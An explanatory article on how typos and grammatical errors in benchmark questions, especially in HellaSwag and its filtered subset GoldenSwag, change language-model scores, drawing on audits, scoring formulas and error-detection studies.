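# Testing language models on text with errors: clean and noisy versions of benchmarks

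## Benchmark scores and errors in the input

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Developers use these scores to compare models and to decide how to train the next one, so it matters what affects a score besides the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. The spelling and grammar of the questions also affect scores. Many benchmarks contain unintended mistakes, while most others are cleaner than what people type into a chatbot.

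ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, includes the question "What best describes skin?" Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a paper on a software tool for altering text, records a model choosing the right option, "flexible". With two typos the question becomes "Whaft best describeSS skin?", and the same model chooses "brittle". What can anyone conclude from the wrong answer? Ignorance about skin is an unlikely explanation here, because the model got the clean question right. But someone who had only the misspelled question would see a lost point and have no means of telling ignorance from trouble with the spelling. (The example is also a picked one. Over all 1,172 questions, typos of this kind lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average.)

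### Items and scoring

An item is one benchmark question with all its parts. In multiple choice, these are the prompt, the answer options and the answer key, which records the option that counts as correct. The wrong options are called distractors. In the skin item, "flexible" is the correct option and "brittle" is a distractor. Tran added typos to the prompt and left the options and key unchanged, but errors already in a benchmark can be in the prompt, the correct option or a distractor.

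Evaluators score such items in two main ways. In scoring by generation, the model receives the prompt with all the options and writes an answer, usually the number or letter of an option, which a program compares with the key. In scoring by log-likelihood the model writes nothing. The evaluator places each option in turn after the prompt and reads off how probable the model finds that text, and the most probable option counts as the model's answer. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a critique of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, use the mean log-likelihood:

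$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \log P(y_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $S$ is the set of positions that are scored, normally those of the option. The score is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to these tokens, each given the text before it. The score is never above zero, and the option with the score closest to zero is chosen.

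Log-probabilities are averaged over tokens because options differ in length. Every extra token lowers the sum, so the sum can favour short options, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one option has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, and another has a single token with probability 0.2. The sums of the natural logarithms are −2.77 and −1.61, so the shorter option scores higher. The means are −1.39 and −1.61, so the longer option scores higher. Averaging does not fully remove the effect of length, however. Chizhov and colleagues found that longer options tended to get higher means.

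In another variant, the evaluator lists the options in the prompt with letters and compares only the probabilities of the letters. A typo in an option then only changes the context in which the model picks a letter, whereas if the evaluator scores the full text of the options, the typo directly affects the average through the probabilities of the misspelled tokens. A typo in the prompt is part of the context with either method.

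The choice between log-likelihood and generation depends partly on access to the model's token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used generation for closed models because outsiders cannot get those probabilities. Small models often fail to produce an answer in the requested form, and Chizhov and colleagues used generation only for models of about 32 billion parameters. The two methods can give different scores. On the same HellaSwag items, Qwen 2.5 32B got 84% by log-likelihood and 92% by generation, while OLMo 2 32B got 87% and 86%. A difference between scores on the clean and misspelled versions of a benchmark is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator scored both in the same way.

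### Tokens and misspellings

Most language models receive text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. OpenAI estimates that a token in English averages roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into several. Even a capital letter or a leading space can change the token.

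A misspelled word is seldom in a tokenizer's vocabulary, so it is usually split into smaller pieces. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is a single token, while the misspelling "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg". The word looks almost the same to a human reader, but instead of a token it saw constantly in training, the model receives two that it has rarely, if ever, seen side by side. How badly a word breaks up depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those that keep whole words together are more vulnerable to a single wrong character than those that use smaller pieces throughout.

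Models can often put a word back together after it has been split into several tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are single tokens in Llama2-7B and either cut the correctly spelled word into arbitrary pieces ("cats" into "ca" and "ts") or introduced a typo, which also splits the word. At each layer, they checked whether the model's internal representation of the last piece was closest to that of the original word. At the best layer, it was for more than 80% of the words that were only cut, but for only about 40% of the words with typos.

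The unfamiliar split into tokens causes only part of the harm, and the wrong letters also cause some themselves. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) supports the first point. When models were given prompts with unusual splits but unchanged spelling, they usually still understood the task, although their outputs varied. One of Tran's examples shows that an error can do harm without adding tokens. In "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", "off" is a common word and the number of tokens stays the same, yet a model that had answered "wind" switched to "snow".

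Larger models handle typos better. Tsuji and colleagues had models name a word from its definition, using only definitions that each model could solve when they were clean, and then inserted one stray character into the most important token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and to 95% for the one with 27 billion. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Some research models, such as those trained in *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), have no tokenizer and read text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. A typo changes a byte or two of their input without changing how the rest of the word is split.

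### What a score is evidence of

Nobody can measure scientific knowledge or common sense directly, as one measures height. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing being tested. Of the benchmark papers reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

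The review recommends, among other things, measuring the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. A knowledge test whose questions contain errors also measures tolerance of errors, because a model must work out what each question was meant to be as well as know the answer. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) make the same point about badly written items in general in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice items. When a model fails on such an item, nobody can tell whether it lacked the skill or misread the writing.

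Typos in a benchmark can make the less knowledgeable model score higher. In a hypothetical example, model A knows the answers to 80% of the questions and is unaffected by typos. Model B knows 85% but gets one in ten of those wrong when every question contains typos. B leads by 85% to 80% on the clean text, but its score falls to 76.5% on the misspelled text while A's stays at 80%. A reader who treats the benchmark as a pure knowledge test would then wrongly conclude that A knows more. If typos affected B slightly less, the two models would tie, and the scores would not show that B knows more but handles typos worse.

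Validity depends on the claim being made, though. Bean and colleagues count a test's relevance to real-world settings, known as ecological validity, among the things that bear on construct validity. If the claim is that a model can help people who type carelessly on their phones, a test with error-free questions leaves out the typing errors the model would have to handle.

### Language errors, wrong keys and rewordings

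Typos and bad grammar are easy to confuse with two other things that affect scores. One is a wrong answer key. If the key for the skin item said "brittle", a model that correctly answered "flexible" would lose the point, and fixing the spelling in the question would not help. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that wrong keys limit the achievable score on the benchmark ArabicMMLU to about 96%. A typo usually doesn't limit the achievable score, because a good enough model can still work out the intended question.

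Wrong answer keys also persist because the makers of a benchmark freeze its labels at release and later benchmarks copy them with their errors, as Land and Daniel M. (2026) describe in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, an AI auditor and a second reviewer rejected or questioned the keys of 125 items. Without those items, all twelve models scored two to three points higher, and their order hardly changed. Part of that gain comes from the selection, since the auditor looked mainly at questions that models had missed or disagreed on. Counts of "errors" in a benchmark often combine wrong keys with other faults, so a figure like the 6.49% of faulty questions that *Jais 3* cites for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, does not measure how many typos the benchmark contains.

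Rewording can also change a model's score, even when every word is correct. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, replaced the correct options in ARC-Easy, the easier companion of ARC-Challenge, with whichever of several paraphrases a small model found most probable. Accuracy, scored by log-likelihood, rose by about 8 points. When they did this to the incorrect options instead, it fell by about 12 points. Because they always chose the most probable paraphrase, these figures are closer to the largest possible effect than to a typical one, but they show that log-likelihood scoring favours familiar phrasing.

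The distinction between typos and rewording matters for experiments. If a researcher asks a chatbot to rewrite questions "the way a hurried user would", the result will probably contain both, and a lower score cannot be attributed to the typos. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how sensitive models are to changes in their prompts, separates the two partly for this reason and reports results for each.

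### Accidental and injected errors

Language errors differ in how they got into the text. Accidental errors are introduced unintentionally when a benchmark is made, for instance by a careless question writer or through source text that nobody proofread. Their rate is unknown until someone checks. They also come without a corrected version of the question, so someone has to write one before the model's answers to the two versions can be compared. Accidental errors may also be unevenly spread, and if there are more in the distractors than in the correct options, for example, they can give the answer away.

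Injected errors are errors that a researcher adds on purpose, by a known procedure and at a known rate. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on tests of legal ability, adds one typo in every two, three or four words by deleting a character ("lgal" for "legal"), swapping two characters ("elgal") or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard ("lehal"). Because the clean question is still available for comparison, researchers can attribute any change in the result to the typos, apart from chance variation between runs of the same model.

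That only works if the changed question still has the same answer. Romanou and colleagues call a change semantics-preserving, or meaning-preserving, when it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information that the model needs to find it. A typo that turned "1950" into "1590" in a history question would fail this test. Another weakness of injected errors is that they only imitate the errors people make. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) experimented with artificial typos and imitations of learners' English. People checked that the altered prompts kept their meaning, but the paper still limits its conclusions to the generated text and does not extend them to what people naturally type.

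Chizhov and colleagues want all the text of a benchmark's main test to be correct, including the distractors, and would measure tolerance of errors on a separate version with injected errors. The alternative is to draw the main test from text as people write it and leave the errors in, so that the headline score reflects them. The concern behind this alternative is that clean benchmarks can overestimate how well a model will handle the questions users actually type. Romanou and colleagues share this concern, although they work with injected errors.

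## How accidental errors change a score

Accidental errors can lower or raise a benchmark score. An error in the prompt or the correct option tends to make an item harder, while an error in a distractor tends to make it easier. HellaSwag, the benchmark that Chizhov and colleagues examined most closely, contains many errors of both kinds.

### Where the error is

In an invented item with two options, the model picks the option whose mean log-likelihood is closest to zero. Neither option contains an error. The correct option gets −2.0 and the distractor −1.9, so the model gets the item wrong. If a typo in the distractor lowered its mean to −2.4, the model would pick the correct option and gain the point, though it would be no better at the subject.

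A typo in the correct option can make the model get an item wrong. If the model gives the correct option a score of −2.0 and the distractor −2.2, it answers correctly. If a typo lowers the correct option's score to −2.5, the model picks the distractor instead.

With four options, an error in the correct option affects the result differently from an error in a distractor. The correct option must score higher than all three distractors, so an error that lowers its score can make the answer wrong if any one of them then scores higher. An error in a distractor changes the result only if that distractor was ahead of the correct option and the correct option scores higher than the other two.

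An error in the prompt hurts a model's performance when it obscures something the model needs to tell the options apart. The wrong verb form in "People is around the field" obscures nothing important, but a garbled noun might.

Why should a mistake make a text less probable to a model in the first place? Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a theory. They treat a text as the product of a message $m$ that somebody wants to convey and of how correctly that person puts it into words. Each error has a small probability $\epsilon$, and there are $K$ different errors to make at any step. For a correct text $s$ and a version $s'$ of it with $D$ errors, their assumptions give approximately

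$$P(s) \approx P(m)(1-\epsilon), \qquad P(s') \approx P(m)(1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{\epsilon}{K}\right)^{D}$$

and therefore

$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx D \log\frac{K}{\epsilon}.$$

The probability of the message cancels out, so each error lowers the log-probability by a fixed amount. If $\epsilon$ were 0.01 and $K$ were 100 (invented values), that amount would be about 9.2. Averaging over tokens reduces the effect, especially in long options. If an error left the number of tokens unchanged, it would lower the mean by 0.7 in an option of 13 tokens and by 0.2 in one of 41.

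The options of a benchmark item, however, convey different messages, so the message term does not cancel and can easily outweigh the drop in probability caused by an error. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. An error in a distractor therefore favours the correct option but does not guarantee that it scores higher.

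The arithmetic applies only when the evaluator scores the full text of the options. A model that writes its answer may still mistake the correct option for a wrong one if the option's text is garbled.

### How HellaSwag got its errors

The errors in HellaSwag come from the way it was built. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) set out to make a test of common sense that people would find easy and models hard. Each item gives the beginning of a short text and four endings, one of which really followed. The beginnings and correct endings come from ActivityNet Captions, a collection of captions describing what happens in videos, and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The three wrong endings were generated by the first GPT model, released in 2018, after further training on each source.

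They then applied adversarial filtering to the distractors. In each round, they trained BERT-Large, another language model, to tell real endings from generated ones on 80% of the items. In the other 20%, they replaced the generated endings that BERT easily detected with new ones from GPT. They repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Its final accuracy was 25.5% on the video captions, about the same as guessing among four options, and 41.1% on WikiHow.

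By then, people also struggled with the captions, picking the right ending only 60% of the time. So crowd workers reviewed the items, each shown with one real ending and five generated ones. The makers kept the three generated endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two before the next round. Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%. The final benchmark has 70,000 items, about 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow.

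No one checked the spelling or grammar at any point in this process. Filtering with BERT may have removed some garbled distractors, since BERT could learn to recognise them. The human review probably had the opposite effect, because a worker asked for the most likely ending will confidently reject one that is not proper English, and the endings that workers rejected most firmly were kept.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, published an item with errors in both the prompt and the answer choices. The prompt describes men playing lacrosse and includes the sentence "People is around the field watching the game." In the official answer, the men are running "side to side of the ield", and in one distractor they are "watching int lacrosse playing". Another distractor, in which they are running around in a field playing lacrosse, has no typos and fits at least as well as the official answer, so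 the answer key is also doubtful.

Chizhov and colleagues attribute most of the poor language in the ActivityNet items to machine generation. That can explain errors in the distractors, but not "People is around the field" or "ield", because the benchmark's makers took the prompts and correct endings from the captions.

### Error counts and accuracy

In the 2026 version of their paper, Chizhov and colleagues audited all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set. They found errors in 30.9% of the prompts and 24.1% of the correct options. In 68.6% of the items, at least one distractor contained an error.

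The last figure looks much worse than the others partly because there are three distractors and only one correct option. If errors fell independently on each distractor, a rate of about 32% per distractor would produce that figure, compared with 24% for the correct options. Errors are therefore more common in the distractors, but not nearly three times as common.

The audit also gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small, one-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the items with errors in each place. The model's accuracy on the whole set was 0.62. The last column below is calculated from the other figures, which are rounded, so it is approximate.

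| Place of the error | Share of items | Accuracy on these items | Accuracy on all other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 30.9% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Correct option | 24.1% | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Distractors | 68.6% | 0.65 | 0.55 |

As expected, the model did worse where the prompt or the correct option had an error, and better where a distractor did. The difference is smallest for prompts, which is consistent with a prompt error affecting all the options alike. Taken at face value, the distractor errors would have raised the overall score by 6 or 7 points, and the other errors would have lowered it by about 4. Together, HellaSwag's errors would have made this model look slightly better than it is.

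But these differences are only correlations, because the errors were not assigned to items at random. Items with errors also differ from the rest in other ways, and any of those could affect accuracy.

If most errors in correct options are in ActivityNet captions, part of the low 0.54 may come from other things that make those captions hard. Surge AI found the ActivityNet items especially bad, and Chizhov and colleagues found them harder for models scored by log-likelihood.

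Length could explain the high figure for distractors. The generated WikiHow endings average 41 tokens and the ActivityNet ones 13, so a WikiHow distractor has more room for an error, and WikiHow items are easier for these models. The lengths of the options within an item matter too. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy was 0.72 when the correct option was the longest and 0.59 when a distractor was, a larger difference than any in the table.

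Many items also count in more than one row. The lacrosse item counts in all three, so any effect of its distractor error is also included in the figure for prompts. Finally, a distractor with bad grammar is often absurd as well. One that Surge AI lists has a woman "in lobotomized after that one eyeshadow song". A model could reject it for its grammar or its meaning, and the accuracy figures don't show which. Comparing results on the original items with results on corrected versions could separate the two effects.

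### Running the benchmark without prompts

If errors in distractors give the answer away, a model should do well without the prompt. Chizhov and colleagues tested this by deleting the prompts and scoring only the endings. Every model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. On average, about 68% of the predictions matched those made with the prompt.

Llama 3.2 1B chose the same ending with and without the prompt on 69% of items. It was right both times on 43% and chose the same wrong ending on 26%. It was right only with the prompt on another 19%, and only without it on 4%, so its accuracy was 62% with prompts and 47% without them. On the remaining items it chose two different wrong endings. Replacing the prompts with a passage of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler, gave similar results. Across the eight small models tested this way, an average of 64%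 of predictions stayed the same, compared with 70% for the same models with no prompt at all.

Memorisation seems a poor explanation, because a model that had seen the items with their answers in training would tend to repeat right answers, and these models also repeated many wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for a sample of HellaSwag items and found none, although their method misses many items that are online.

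The endings alone evidently contain a lot of information about which one is correct. A prediction also stays the same when the prompt supports the ending that was already the most probable, as a good prompt often will, so the models do not necessarily ignore the prompt in 68% of cases. Prompts clearly help. Qwen 2.5 32B, a much larger model, went from 70% to 92% when it read the prompt and wrote its answer. For OLMo 2 32B, scored in the same way, only half of the predictions stayed the same.

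The runs also don't show which features of the endings the models used. These could include grammar, length, general plausibility and the difference in style between human and GPT text. An older experiment suggests that grammar may matter little. Before building HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on its predecessor, SWAG, which had the same format but distractors from an older generator. BERT's accuracy was 86.7% with the prompts, 74.8% without them, and 60.4% when the words of every ending were also shuffled. Shuffling destroys the grammar of all the endings equally, so most of what BERT used must have been in the choice of words. Typos could have contributed, since misspelled words survive shuffling. BERT had been trained on thousands of such items, though, and today's models are usually tested on HellaSwag without any special training.

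A model may also infer the question from the options and then answer it. Balepur and colleagues tried to separate this from guessing by having three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) answer from the options alone and also guess the missing question. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the models got the answer right but guessed the wrong question. This definition reduced the share of suspicious items from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. On HellaSwag, 31% of the items still had a shortcut. That is strong evidence of a flaw in the options, but the shortcut can be any cue, including an odd topic or a difference in length.

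One could test the role of grammar directly by correcting the language of the distractors, changing nothing else, and repeating the runs without prompts. If accuracy then fell towards 25%, that would show the models had been using grammar as a cue to the answer.

### Detectors that disagree

All of these error counts depend on the person or model that labeled the errors. The 2025 version of the paper by Chizhov and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to label the same 10,042 items. The model marked 40.5% of prompts and 7.1% of correct options as ungrammatical or nonsensical, and 39.4% of items as having an ungrammatical distractor. The corresponding 2026 figures are 30.9%, 24.1% and 68.6%. The rate for prompts fell by about a quarter while the rate for correct options more than tripled, even though the older category also included nonsense. A stricter detector alone would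 not explain these changes, because it would have raised all the rates.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. They specified which option was supposed to be correct, and that may have made Claude lenient towards it.

The two sets of labels also disagree on how much more common errors are in distractors than in correct options. By the same calculation as before, the 2025 labels imply an error rate of about 15% per distractor, at least twice the rate for correct options. In the 2026 labels, the distractor rate is only about a third higher. The 2025 labels therefore suggest that bad grammar is a good sign of a wrong answer in HellaSwag, while the 2026 labels suggest it is a weak one.

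Balepur and colleagues had language models check items against 19 rules for writing exam questions, one of which requires the question and the options to fit together grammatically. By their count, 68% of HellaSwag items broke this rule. The rate was higher, 79%, in GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag from which Chizhov and colleagues had removed faulty items, including those that Claude marked as ungrammatical. Claude's check and the rule differed somewhat, since each part of an item can be correct by itself and still not fit the others. Also, 98% of GoldenSwag comes from WikiHow, and Balepur and colleagues' models may have flagged items because of the format of those articles, which includes tags such as "[header]" and "[step]".

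It is also unclear how far to trust any such judge. Balepur and colleagues compared theirs with human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human labels in 82% of cases across all 19 rules. But always answering "no flaw" would have matched them in 74%, and the model's kappa was only 0.53. An error rate from a judge of this quality could be much too high or much too low.

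The best-known figure for HellaSwag is older than all of these and comes from human reviewers. Surge AI's workers checked 300 random items from the validation set and found 107 of them faulty, or 36%. They marked an item if another ending was at least as good as the official one, or if they could rule out a distractor without reading the prompt. Bad grammar in a distractor could meet the second condition, but a typo in the prompt met neither, so the 36% is not the share of items with errors, as it is often described. With 300 items, the sampling error is about 5 points either way, so chance does not explain the gap between 36% and 68.6%, which measure different things.

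These disagreements also limit what we can conclude from the accuracy figures for Llama 3.2 1B. If a detector misses many errors, some of the items it labels clean will contain errors, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups will shrink. If it flags text that is odd but correct, the difference will partly reflect how the model handles odd text.

### Beyond HellaSwag

Few benchmarks have distractors as crude as HellaSwag's, and where errors occur depends on the benchmark's design. Chizhov and colleagues turned their checks into a software package, BenCheck, and applied it to PIQA, Global PIQA and Winogrande. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways to do an everyday physical task would work. Global PIQA extends this task to many languages. Crowd workers wrote PIQA, so it has no machine-written options where errors would naturally collect. In Winogrande, the model chooses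 which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The options share nearly all their text, so a typo in the sentence is likely to affect both.

Balepur and colleagues offer a wider comparison, with ten models on twelve benchmarks. The models wrote out their choices, so the scores did not depend on averaging token probabilities. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 0.75 on items that broke at least two of the 19 writing rules and 0.84 on the others. The difference was small for PIQA (0.90 and 0.93) and larger for CommonsenseQA (0.77 and 0.89), another benchmark written by crowd workers. No comparison was possible for HellaSwag because all its sampled items broke at least two rules.

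These figures suggest that bad writing usually lowers models' scores, but the rules cover far more than typos and grammar. Ambiguous questions and implausible distractors are among the most common faults, and implausible distractors ought to make an item easier. Like the HellaSwag figures, these also compare different items, so the scores may differ because writers had more trouble phrasing the hard questions well.

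When Balepur and colleagues removed the badly written items, the models' ranking changed as well as their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less.

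## Removing errors from an existing benchmark

When a benchmark contains accidental errors, researchers have to make the clean version from the faulty one. They can drop the items with errors, correct them by hand, or have a language model correct them. Dropping items changes the set of questions, though the wording of the remaining items stays the same. Correcting items keeps all the questions, but an edit can change which answer is right.

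### Dropping items

GoldenSwag is HellaSwag with many of its items removed. In *What the HellaSwag?*, the earlier version of their critique, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) passed the 10,042 validation items through ten filters. The first seven used labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which labelled every item in two rounds. In one round it looked for bad grammar and nonsense. In the other it read each item as four complete short texts and judged whether the official answer was the best, whether another was just as good, and whether all four were implausible. The last three filters used the lengths of the options and the answers of the ten models under test.

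| Items dropped | Items that fit | Dropped at this step | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 6 | 6 | 10,036 |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical prompt | 4,065 | 4,064 | 5,972 |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical correct option | 711 | 191 | 5,781 |
| Ungrammatical distractor | 3,953 | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Official answer not the best | 370 | 89 | 3,717 |
| All options nonsensical | 409 | 23 | 3,694 |
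| Several correct options | 2,121 | 583 | 3,111 |
| Shortest option over 30% shorter than the longest | 802 | 96 | 3,015 |
| Shortest option 15–30% shorter, and the longest is correct | 1,270 | 414 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of ten models right without the prompt | 3,963 | 1,076 | 1,525 |

The final set has 1,525 items, or 15.2% of the original. An item that fits several filters is counted only under the first one that removes it. For example, Claude disputed the official answer in 370 items, but earlier filters had already removed 281 of them. The three filters that cover grammar account for 73% of all dropped items, although two of them also cover nonsense.

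Chizhov and colleagues then scored their models on both sets by mean log-likelihood. The smaller models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the larger ones scored higher. Without the prompts, the smaller models fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

GoldenSwag is what remains of HellaSwag after ten filters, and several of them would change scores even if every sentence in HellaSwag had perfect grammar. The difference in scores between the two benchmarks therefore doesn't show that bad grammar had been helping the small models and hurting the large ones.

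The last filter removes items that the tested models could answer without the prompt, and eight of the ten models are small. This partly explains the low scores without prompts on GoldenSwag. The filter also lowers scores with the prompt, because models tend to choose the same option with or without it. Based on the published tallies, Llama 3.2 1B answered 62% of all items correctly with the prompt, but only about 37% of those it had missed without the prompt. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the figures are 84% and a little over 60%.

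The length filters also remove items that suited small models, since Llama 3.2 1B did better when the correct option was the longest. Other filters should raise scores by dropping items with more than one good answer, since every model scored higher when Chizhov and colleagues accepted any option that Claude considered as good as the official one. A large model that fails mainly on such doubtful items gains from their removal, while a small model that relied on length and plausibility loses more from the filters that target those cues. These effects would produce the observed pattern even if grammar contributed nothing, and the published scores cannot rule this out.

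Dropping also changed the subject matter. Claude found 95.7% of the ActivityNet prompts ungrammatical, against 12.9% of those from WikiHow, so the prompt filter alone left at most about 140 of the 3,243 ActivityNet items. By the end there were 27, alongside 1,498 from WikiHow. In the 2026 version of their paper, the authors themselves warn that filtering removes most of the items from one of the two sources. GoldenSwag is in effect a test on how-to articles, and someone who wants to know how a model handles descriptions of everyday scenes can learn little from it. (WikiHow items are the easier ones for these models, so the change of source should have raised the small models' scores. Since they fell, the other filters must have outweighed it.)

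A smaller benchmark is also less precise. For a model with 60% accuracy, the sampling error is about 1 point either way with 10,042 items and about 2.5 points with 1,525.

### Checking GoldenSwag against writing rules

BenchMarker, the toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, offers an outside check on GoldenSwag. Its 19 rules for writing multiple-choice items come from a 2006 study of nursing exams. They require, among other things, exactly one best answer, plausible distractors, options of similar length and numerical options in order. They also forbid "all of the above" and questions built around "NOT" or "EXCEPT". For each rule, a language model receives a separate prompt with a definition and six examples, three of them flawed, and returns a verdict with an explanation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the full check costs 10 to 15 cents per item. Teachers who use the rules consider an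 item unacceptable if it breaks two or more of them.

Balepur and colleagues ran the toolkit on samples of both sets and had ten models answer the questions.

| | HellaSwag | GoldenSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Items with several correct options | 18% | 4% |
| Items with options of unequal length | 52% | 43% |
| Items with grammatical inconsistency | 68% | 79% |
| Items with a shortcut in the options | 31% | 34% |
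| Average share of the 19 rules broken | 42% | 44% |
| Average accuracy of ten models | 78% | 84% |

The filters for wrong and multiple answers evidently worked, and the rise in accuracy agrees with what Chizhov and colleagues saw in their larger models. The change in shortcuts is small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in grammatical inconsistency is too large for that. This rise looks odd because Claude had filtered the set for grammar three times.

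But the rule requires only that the options fit the question and share a grammatical structure. The example of a violation is "The moon orbits an object that orbits the", followed by the option "mars". Every word is spelled correctly, but "the mars" is ungrammatical. An item whose options switch between a verb phrase and a full sentence would also fail, even without typos. Conversely, "side to side of the ield" could pass, because the misspelled noun still fits its sentence. None of the 19 rules is about spelling. The closest one requires clear and unambiguous wording, which a harmless typo need not violate. So the 79% is no evidence that GoldenSwag has more typos than HellaSwag, nor does it show that Claude's filtering failed.

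GoldenSwag has a higher rate of grammatical inconsistencies than the benchmark it was filtered from because the items it kept already had them more often than the items it dropped. The two percentages imply that about 66% of the dropped items had them. Nearly all the remaining items come from WikiHow, and their format is a likely reason for the higher rate. Balepur and colleagues describe GoldenSwag as adding the inconsistencies and suggest automated filtering as a possible cause, but removing items cannot introduce errors into the rest.

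### Rewriting by hand

A person who rewrites an item starts with the faulty text and the answer key and tries to produce the text the item's writer meant. This is trivial for many typos, such as "ield" for "field" or "People is" for "People are". The rewritten item stays in the benchmark, so the mix of subjects and sources stays the same.

Some errors are hard to correct because nobody can tell what the writer meant. Others are in text generated by a language model, such as HellaSwag's distractors, some of which have no correct version to restore. An editor who turns a garbled distractor into sensible English has to invent its meaning, and may make it too good an answer. In one HellaSwag item, a man is sitting on a roof, and the official answer is that he "starts pulling up roofing on a roof". One distractor is that he "is ripping level tiles off". If an editor changed "level tiles" to "roof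 tiles", the item would have two right answers.

Editors can also introduce a bias if they know which option is correct. An editor who carefully polishes the correct option but only skims the distractors will leave more errors in the distractors, which is the kind of cue that cleaning should remove. Hiding the answer key from the editor prevents this, but someone else then has to check that the key is still correct after the edits.

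Some errors look like typos but change a question's correct answer. ThaiExam, a benchmark of Thai school and professional exams, contains text that software read from scanned pages. The Stanford AI Lab, in a summary of its research on flawed questions, reports that the software sometimes misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar-looking three. This makes the answer key wrong, but the question can still be grammatical, so a proofreader needs the original page to notice and correct the error.

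Proofreading a large benchmark also takes a lot of work and subject knowledge. MMLU alone has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and a proofreader without the relevant training may "correct" a technical term that was right.

### Rewriting with a model

Language models can rewrite thousands of items cheaply, and Balepur and colleagues tested how well they do it. They gave TruthfulQA items, along with the flaws BenchMarker had found in them, to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B, and asked the models to rewrite the items without those flaws. Then they ran BenchMarker again on the rewritten items.

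| Model | Items breaking two or more rules, before and after | Items with no flaw after | Items with a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97%, 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97%, 68% | 26% | 62% |

All three models fixed a good share of the flaws, but most rewritten items still broke at least two rules, and more than half had a new flaw.

But some of these new flaws may be false alarms. BenchMarker applies 19 judgements to each item, and its judges often disagree with people. If each judgement wrongly flagged 3% of sound items (an invented rate) and the mistakes were independent, $1 - 0.97^{19}$, or 44%, of sound items would get at least one false flag. Running the judges twice on unchanged items would show how many "new" flaws come from noise alone.

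The task was also much harder than correcting typos. TruthfulQA items often break a rule against what teachers call convergence, where the correct option combines elements that recur in the distractors. A model can fix that only by writing new options, whereas correcting "ield" changes one letter. A model told to fix only spelling would have far fewer opportunities to do harm, so the 56–68% is a poor estimate of how often it would. The figure does show what can happen when a model is asked more generally to improve an item.

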